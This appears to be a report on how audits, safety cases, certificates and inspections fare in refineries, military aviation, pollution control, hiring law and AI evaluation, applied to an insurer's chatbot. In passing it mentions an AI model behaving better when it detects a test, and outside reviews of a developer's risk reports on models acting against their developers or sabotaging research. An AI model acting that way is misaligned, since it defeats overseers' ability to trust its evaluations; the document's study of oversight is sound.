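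Reading the answers would take the most work. For an 80% chance of detecting that the guardrail had halved the rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 0.1%, the insurer would need about 23,500 conversations in each group, which it has enough traffic to collect in a month. At two minutes each, claims staff would spend nearly 1,600 hours grading them. An automatic judge could greatly reduce this time by picking out the suspicious answers, provided it was equally good at spotting bad answers from both versions. Staff should also count the good answers that the guardrail blocked, since a guardrail that blocked everything would reduce harmful answers to zero.

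## Certificates, safety cases and training in other industries

A hospital can judge a surgical checklist by counting deaths, because some of its patients die every month. A refinery may run for decades without a major explosion, so its managers have to judge their precautions by something that happens more often. Before 2005, BP's American refineries mostly used worker injury rates.

### Injury rates at Texas City

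On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel. The panel visited all five of BP's US refineries, interviewed managers and staff, and surveyed the workforce.

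The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal accidents, such as falls and vehicle collisions, usually hurt one person. Process accidents are leaks, fires and explosions, and companies prevent them by inspecting pipes, testing alarms and controlling pressure. A refinery where everyone holds the handrail can still have a corroded pipe. BP had greatly improved its personal safety, and it mistook falling injury rates for evidence that it was also controlling process risks.

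BP had other information that could have corrected the mistake, but made poor use of it:

- The company tracked some measures of process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they showed.
- Inspections and tests of equipment were overdue, and audits kept finding the same faults.
- Auditors mainly checked that the refineries had the management systems the law required. BP does not seem to have used the audits to find out whether those systems worked.
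- Managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so formal reports to senior executives no longer showed how each refinery was doing.
- Head office started so many initiatives that it overloaded refinery staff, which may have made process safety worse.

BP's programme did make personal injuries less common, and the injury figures became misleading only when managers used them to judge the risk of an explosion. The people misled included BP's own leaders, so it is hard to see the figures as a display for outsiders. The Baker panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever held back safety spending to save money.

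Under its terms of reference, the panel left the causes of the explosion to other investigators, so its findings don't prove that better measures would have prevented it. Other companies also relied on injury rates, and most of their refineries did not explode.

The panel told BP to use both lagging indicators, which count past failures such as leaks, and leading indicators, which track the state of the defences, such as the number of overdue inspections. It also wanted an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years. The CSB called for a board member with expertise in process safety and a better system for reporting incidents. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of process-safety indicators for the industry.

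BP was slower to change its refinery. In 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million after the US workplace safety regulator accused it of failing to correct hazards at Texas City. In April of that year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

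### The Nimrod's safety case

Unlike BP, which was watching the wrong risk, Britain's Ministry of Defence had listed the relevant risk in a *safety case*, but it still lost an aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and Haddon-Cave's later speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) explain how it happened:

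1. Between about 1969 and 1989, the manufacturers made three design changes that together allowed fuel to reach a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm, and people came to regard them as normal.
2. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was both.
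3. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without having read any of BAE's reports.
4. The ministry's own team, which had not read the reports carefully either, later assessed the remaining hazards and rated the fatal one "tolerable".

In November 2004, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

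The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind shows only that the fleet should expect fewer than one every ten years. The refuelling equipment that probably spilled the fuel dated from about 1989, so by 2004 it had gone only about 15 years without a fire, which is compatible with one every five years. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more missions.

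People who are sure of the answer have little reason to read a long report, and the ministry was under heavy pressure to cut costs. Both points fit the explanation based on cost and usefulness, but neither explains why the ministry bought the report. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The simplest explanation is that the rules required a safety case, and nobody who had to approve it insisted on a good one.

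Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were enormous, and outside consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew or repaired the equipment. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. The consultants also set out to argue that the equipment was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it might not be, which is what this report means by verification.

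Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and bringing them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. In 2010 the ministry also set up an independent authority to regulate military aviation. The new name was probably the least important of these changes. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard many of the same complaints, including one about auditors who tended to "chase paper trails".

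Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. His judgement is based on experience, but the review does not compare accident rates with and without them. The RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010, so its later record can't show whether the reforms worked.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes *safety work*, which an organisation does mainly to manage safety, from the *safety of work*, which is the prevention of injury. Writing the Nimrod's safety case was safety work, while replacing a leaking fuel coupling would have made flying safer.

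Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries. The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists their four types:

- *Social* safety work affirms that the organisation values safety.
- *Demonstrated* safety work proves it to outsiders.
- *Administrative* safety work sets rules and makes sure that people follow them.
- *Physical* safety work changes the working environment.

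One objection in the post is that safety is really about helping people deal with risk, which none of the four items on the list describes. The objection has some merit, but the list covers what safety departments do and need not define safety.

Physical safety work has the most direct effect on hazards, and safety professionals seem to find it the hardest to do. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that they concentrated on the other three types of safety work. When their advice conflicted with what line managers wanted, the managers usually got their way. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was supposed to achieve.

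That last finding is a bad sign, but a task can prevent injuries even if the person doing it can't explain how. Rae, Provan and colleagues use the term *safety clutter* for procedures that add nothing to safety, such as a form that repeats the questions on another form. Showing that a procedure is clutter requires comparing people who follow it with people who don't. Few managers want to do this, since anyone who drops a safety procedure may get the blame for the next accident.

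### Phishing training

Researchers have made that comparison for embedded training, a common form of security training. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Many employers send their staff fake ones, and anyone who falls for one immediately gets a short lesson.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had not. Embedded training did little better, reducing failures by just 1.7%, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

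Suppose this means 1.7 percentage points, and that training lowers the share of people who click on a phishing email from 10% to 8.3%. If an attacker sends the email to 20 people, the chance that at least one of them clicks falls from 88% to 82%. With 100 people, the chance is above 99.9% with or without training.

The result was poor partly because hardly anyone studied the lesson. HR Dive reports that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on it, and that a third closed the page without engaging with it. But making people finish it might not help. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a 2024 study of embedded training at another organisation, concluded that even the most susceptible staff fall for phishing because they aren't paying attention, and seldom because they lack knowledge. It attributed any benefit of the training to the regular reminder that phishing exists. Everyone in the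 San Diego trial received fake emails, so it provides less evidence on whether the emails themselves are useful reminders.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. Having employees report suspicious emails worked better. Their reports helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and they kept reporting over long periods without creating too much work for the security team. The reports helped because the company could act on them, whereas training left each person to spot the next email alone.

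Employers have a practical reason to keep the training, because SC Media reports that cyber-insurance policies often require it. This is what DiMaggio and Powell call coercion, but it also fits the explanation based on costs, since an employer that drops the training could lose its insurance. It is harder to explain why insurers require the training. They may be relying on older research, which SC Media describes as contradictory, with some studies showing remarkable improvement. It is also much easier to check whether staff have completed a course than whether they would fall for a real attack.

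### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

The evidence for safety certificates is more encouraging. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the current one, ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 required certain processes and procedures but set no maximum injury rate, so a dangerous workplace could in principle hold the certificate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual US workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer, partly because those that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable workplaces. Certification also seemed to reduce cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

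To separate these effects, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose both groups start with 5 injuries per 100 workers, and the rate then falls to 4.5 in the uncertified group and 3.6 in the certified group. Without certification, the certified group's rate would presumably have fallen to 4.5 as well, so the estimated effect of certification is the further drop from 4.5 to 3.6, a 20% reduction.

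That method removes the advantage that safer workplaces start with, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time. A company might appoint a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the dangerous machines. Certified workplaces might also become more reluctant to record injuries. Even so, 20% is substantial for a standard that only regulates procedures. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 US manufacturers, and that the gains were larger where operations were more complex.

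A Spanish study found a much weaker connection. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a national survey of 5,147 firms:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. The rate was about 13 times as high in certified firms, but this ratio is almost certainly misleading because the figures appear to be averages of each firm's own rate. One death in a firm with five workers would then count as 200 per 1,000, and six such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would be enough to produce their entire average rate of 0.59.

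Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, perhaps because firms there face more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. This is compatible with the American result, because firms in dangerous industries may seek certificates more often even if the safer workplaces within each industry are the ones that seek them. The Spanish study compared firms at one point in time, so it can't show whether their accident rates changed after certification. The American studies are therefore better evidence that certification helps.

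All these studies count accidents to workers, the measure that misled BP. Unlike research on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme, they don't show whether a certificate prevents explosions or major leaks.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has one of the best records of preventing rare disasters. By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it created SUBSAFE to assure the quality of work that keeps submarines watertight. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, notes that the Navy has since lost only one submarine covered by the programme, the *Scorpion*. It sank in 1968 after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

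At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, about 20 more submarines would have sunk by now. Submarines have also improved in other ways, so the drop in losses isn't all due to SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE also produces a great deal of paperwork, so paperwork can't be what was wrong with the Nimrod's safety case. The Navy limited how deep uncertified submarines could dive, whereas the Nimrods kept flying with many hazards unresolved.

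### Safety cases for AI

Some AI companies now write safety cases or something similar. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for them when a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels, and Anthropic's risk reports set out arguments about how much danger its models pose. Kroll and colleagues value such documents because they make a company state specific claims, give evidence for each and name the people who must defend or challenge them.

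Kroll and colleagues also warn that AI documentation can become a "talisman", which reassures people without reducing any risk. Developers may treat a good benchmark score or a filter as if it made the whole system safe, much as BP treated its injury rate. The argument rests mainly on analogies with disasters, so it is hard to tell how many organisations with the same habits never had one. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on whether AI documentation improves safety, and they know of no reliable way to make standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 work in practice. A study like the one on OHSAS 18001 would help, but it would need records of harm from AI as good as the US government's records of injuries.

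Haddon-Cave's criticisms are a reason to ask who writes an AI safety case. A vendor that assesses its own model is in much the same position as BAE, which knew the Nimrod's design but did not fly or maintain it. The insurer therefore needs its own short safety case for the chatbot, written with help from its claims staff.

A safety case also needs a critic who can change the outcome. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect if the dissent was insincere or the group saw it as a formality. They argue that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. QinetiQ was officially independent and had the reports but didn't read them.

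Software companies already have one way to give bad results more influence. Engineers who keep large online services running often agree an "error budget" with management, which sets a limit on acceptable downtime. If a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why in a written review. Kroll and colleagues point out that the arrangement depends on leaders committing to it in advance, which is easier when downtime costs the company money. A wrong answer about flood cover mostly costs the customer, so the insurer may not make that commitment unless someone outside the company requires it.

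## When outside auditors and inspectors make a difference

A regulator or a large customer could insist that an outside auditor examine the insurer's chatbot. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the auditor checks and whom the auditor depends on. Power complained that auditors tend to check an organisation's controls instead of its work, and in Burnat and Davidson's model an audit adds little if the auditor depends on the vendor. An *independent audit* here means a check by people whom the organisation does not choose, pay or control. Few audits meet that definition, because most organisations hire their own auditors. In one Indian state, researchers changed this and measured the results.

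### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that submitted no audit risked closure.

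*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them. Institutional theory doesn't explain much here, because a factory gained very little trust from an audit that everyone knew was unreliable. Factories bought bad audits because they were the cheapest way to meet the requirement.

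Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 factories that needed these audits in two industrial regions and chose about half at random for a new system. It ran for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
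- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

A 20% re-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invented ten readings, the chance that the colleges re-measured none of them would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system. The table shows the results for particles in chimney gases.

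| Share of readings just inside the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors were making up numbers that looked compliant without being suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%.

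The result can't be due to more honest auditors being keener to join the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories that had not chosen it than at factories that had.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower under the new system. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities less than 10% of the time when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten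 times the limit. Truthful reports therefore changed what factories did mainly where they were likely to lead to severe punishment.

The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day, much as an AI model might behave better when it detects a test.

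Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have just kept the money. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. Two years is too short to know whether auditors would eventually have found ways to collude with the colleges.

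The experiment also roughly tests the institutional explanation's prediction that organisations will refuse a free check by an independent body. Factories under the new system paid nothing for their audits, and about the same share submitted one as under the old system (70% against 74% in the first year, and 70% against 64% in the second). Neither the free audits nor the prospect of an honest auditor changed participation much. But the audits were compulsory and the results went to the regulator, not the public, so a voluntary test with a published result might turn out differently.

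Re-checks would need some changes to work for a chatbot. In Gujarat, about 44% of the colleges' readings at factories under the old system were over the limit, so they would soon have contradicted an auditor who reported no violations. Suppose an auditor pretends to have read 1,500 of the insurer's conversations and reports no bad answers. If a second team reads 20% of them, or 300, there is a 55% chance that those contain no bad answers either, in which case the team won't notice the lie. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever commissions the check secretly changes what there is to find and sees whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could add 20 known bad answers to the auditor's sample, and an auditor who still reported none would have to explain why.

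### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors are more obviously independent, because the employer neither hires them nor chooses when they come. California picks some workplaces for safety inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

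It is more likely that workplaces became safer after inspections than that employers discouraged staff from reporting injuries. If employers had done that, staff would have found it easiest to keep quiet about minor injuries, and the average cost of the remaining ones would have risen. The two figures together imply that the average cost per injury fell by nearly a fifth.

All of these employers knew that an inspector might come, so the study measures what an actual visit adds to the threat of one. If the threat also prevents injuries, the total benefit of having inspectors is larger than 9%. The study can't separate the effect of penalties from the effect of inspectors pointing out hazards that nobody had noticed.

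*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from the public policy research funder Arnold Ventures, describes a later trial by the same three researchers. The trial covered a federal programme for the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, especially those with two to four times the average US injury rate. Random inspections reduced serious injuries there as well.

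The 9% is smaller than the 20% Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for safety certificates, but more trustworthy, because the employers did not choose to be inspected.

### The chemical industry's promises

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention. At first, the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that broke their promises.

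In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied whether peer pressure would make the programme's members improve anyway, or whether some would benefit from its good name without doing the work. Pollution was falling across the industry, but the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that members were improving more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

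Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that don't, for instance because they have a worse reputation to repair. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods designed to correct for such differences, with data on 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001, and also found that membership made pollution worse. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe both studies as evidence that such programmes can be "counter-productive", but note that other researchers have found voluntary programmes quite effective.

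Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in separate work that members had fewer accidents. The cost explanation can account for both results. An explosion destroys the company's own factory, but pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company could therefore take the programme's safety advice seriously and neglect its pollution advice, without caring much about its image in either case.

The industry later tightened the programme. By 2002 it was replacing the old codes with a new management system and had added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the research with Lenox helped bring about improvements, and argues that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and some pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

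It is hard to know how much the certificates themselves achieved, because they followed so closely after the new management system and security programme. There is also reason to expect less from them than from the Gujarat reform, because a third-party certificate may not be independent in the sense used here. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited organisation hired the auditor directly.

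Some promises of self-regulation lead to better conduct. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The federal government offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, and some sites committed to doing so. These sites were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to follow through.

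Close surveillance helped while explicit threats didn't, perhaps because a company under threat makes a promise in order to end the threat, then loses interest once the regulator goes away. Companies that volunteer may also have been more willing from the start. Self-policing worked least well at the sites that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

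### Model validation in US banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose on their investments. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance asking banks to have these models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in approving them. The validators were supposed to have enough expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them corrected.

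These validators usually work for the bank, so they don't provide an independent audit. But they have full access to the model and can sometimes stop its use, which many outside auditors can't. Government examiners can also review their work, a little like the colleges in Gujarat.

JPMorgan Chase had the right procedure for checking its models, but it still lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. Its internal reviewers had approved a new model that made the trades look much less risky, and the model's spreadsheets contained errors. The unit responsible for the trades had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly, and it had more influence than they did.

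On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version still calls for validation, independent challenge and oversight of vendors, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

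The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large bank that follows the guidance will validate the model that scores loan applications, but has no guidance for a chatbot that explains the loan to customers. The bank may validate the chatbot anyway, since it already has the staff and customers can still sue.

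### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the best-known law requiring audits of AI deployers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have needed a yearly independent audit for bias by race and gender. They must publish the results and notify applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

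The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such a tool. Employers also have a lot of freedom under the law to decide whether their tool plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, and outsiders can't see how they decided. *Null compliance* is the study's name for this situation, in which the public can't learn anything from the absence of an audit.

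The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer may post a bad result and keep using the tool. But a rejected applicant could use that result in a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

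The city's enforcement agency seldom found the employers that were breaking the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the agency's work. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

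According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, and these were the employers it most needed to find. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. Choosing workplaces at random, as California does, would avoid this problem because inspectors could visit employers that had disclosed nothing and ask how they screen applicants.

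### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders much more access, mostly on terms that the companies set. The leading example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In May 2026, it published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR thought the report had not adequately supported its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinion. The criticism seems to have improved the report, but improving a report is different from changing a decision about a model.

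*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed a later report on the risk that Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

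The reviewers reached these conclusions from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The published review seriously criticised the company, which is some evidence that such reviews are not only for show. But a veto can affect what reviewers choose to write even if the company never uses it.

The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and a place to work. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the whole report. The comparison with Gujarat is mixed:

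| | Gujarat's new system | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially |
| Access | Scheduled visits to the factory | Internal tools and non-public information |
| Publication | Reports go to the regulator | METR publishes after any redactions |
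| Re-checking | Colleges re-measure 20% of readings | No routine re-check announced |
| Consequences | Legal penalties, mostly for the worst polluters | Anthropic decides how to respond |

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

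So METR could publish everything it wrote when it had seen only a report, but much less of its evidence once it had seen the company's secrets. Deeper access usually turns up more that a company has good reason to keep private, so this isn't necessarily bad faith, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second evaluator with the same access could re-check a conclusion like that without making the evidence public, much as the colleges re-checked the auditors.

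An outside check can also help before the evaluator reaches any conclusion. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents only because it was assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026 and came across some that its own search had missed. It might have found them eventually, but having to hand over records made it look again.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but the objection about authority still applies.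 Anthropic has compared the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside a bank, but those examiners represent the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

The point about closeness is harder to judge, since METR has published quite severe criticism of Anthropic. People who understand these systems well enough to examine them will often know the people who build them. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to assign at random, but AI has far fewer qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit work where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A public body could therefore assign evaluators to AI companies for two or three years at a time and pay them from a levy on the industry.

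METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. But each company can see how the evaluator treated the others, and in Gujarat's old audit system a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

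Outside checks may become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, these audits will resemble Gujarat's old system.

Nearly all of this concerns developers. Even if METR established that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's research, the insurer's chatbot could still tell customers that they have flood cover when they don't. Inspections like California's would suit deployers better. US state insurance regulators already send examiners to check how insurers treat their customers. The insurer generally pays for the visit but doesn't choose the examiner. An examiner could pick 1,500 conversations at random from the insurer's logs and compare the chatbot's answers with the policy wording.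 At two minutes each, this would take 50 hours and cost about $1,500 at the claims staff's rate of pay. The insurer couldn't choose easy questions, because they would all come from conversations customers had already had.

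## Published results, liability and staff with authority

Most deployers will never be examined by an outsider. A bad test result could still matter to them if customers could read it, if the deployer had to pay for the errors, or if someone inside the company had the power to act on it. Researchers have studied all three conditions in fields other than AI, and later research has cast doubt on the best-known success.

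### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county's inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s. Restaurants with lower scores got a card showing their numerical score. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in cities that made them display the card.

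The county had inspected restaurants for years, but *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before grade cards were introduced. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average hygiene score rose by 4.4 points.

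The higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. The county had also changed its scoring rules six months before the grade cards were introduced, and Jin and Leslie estimate that this added about 8 points, presumably without making any kitchen cleaner. To rule out leniency, they checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the 20% fall.

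*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) checked that figure with 26 years of hospital data instead of five. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards arrived. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect" there.

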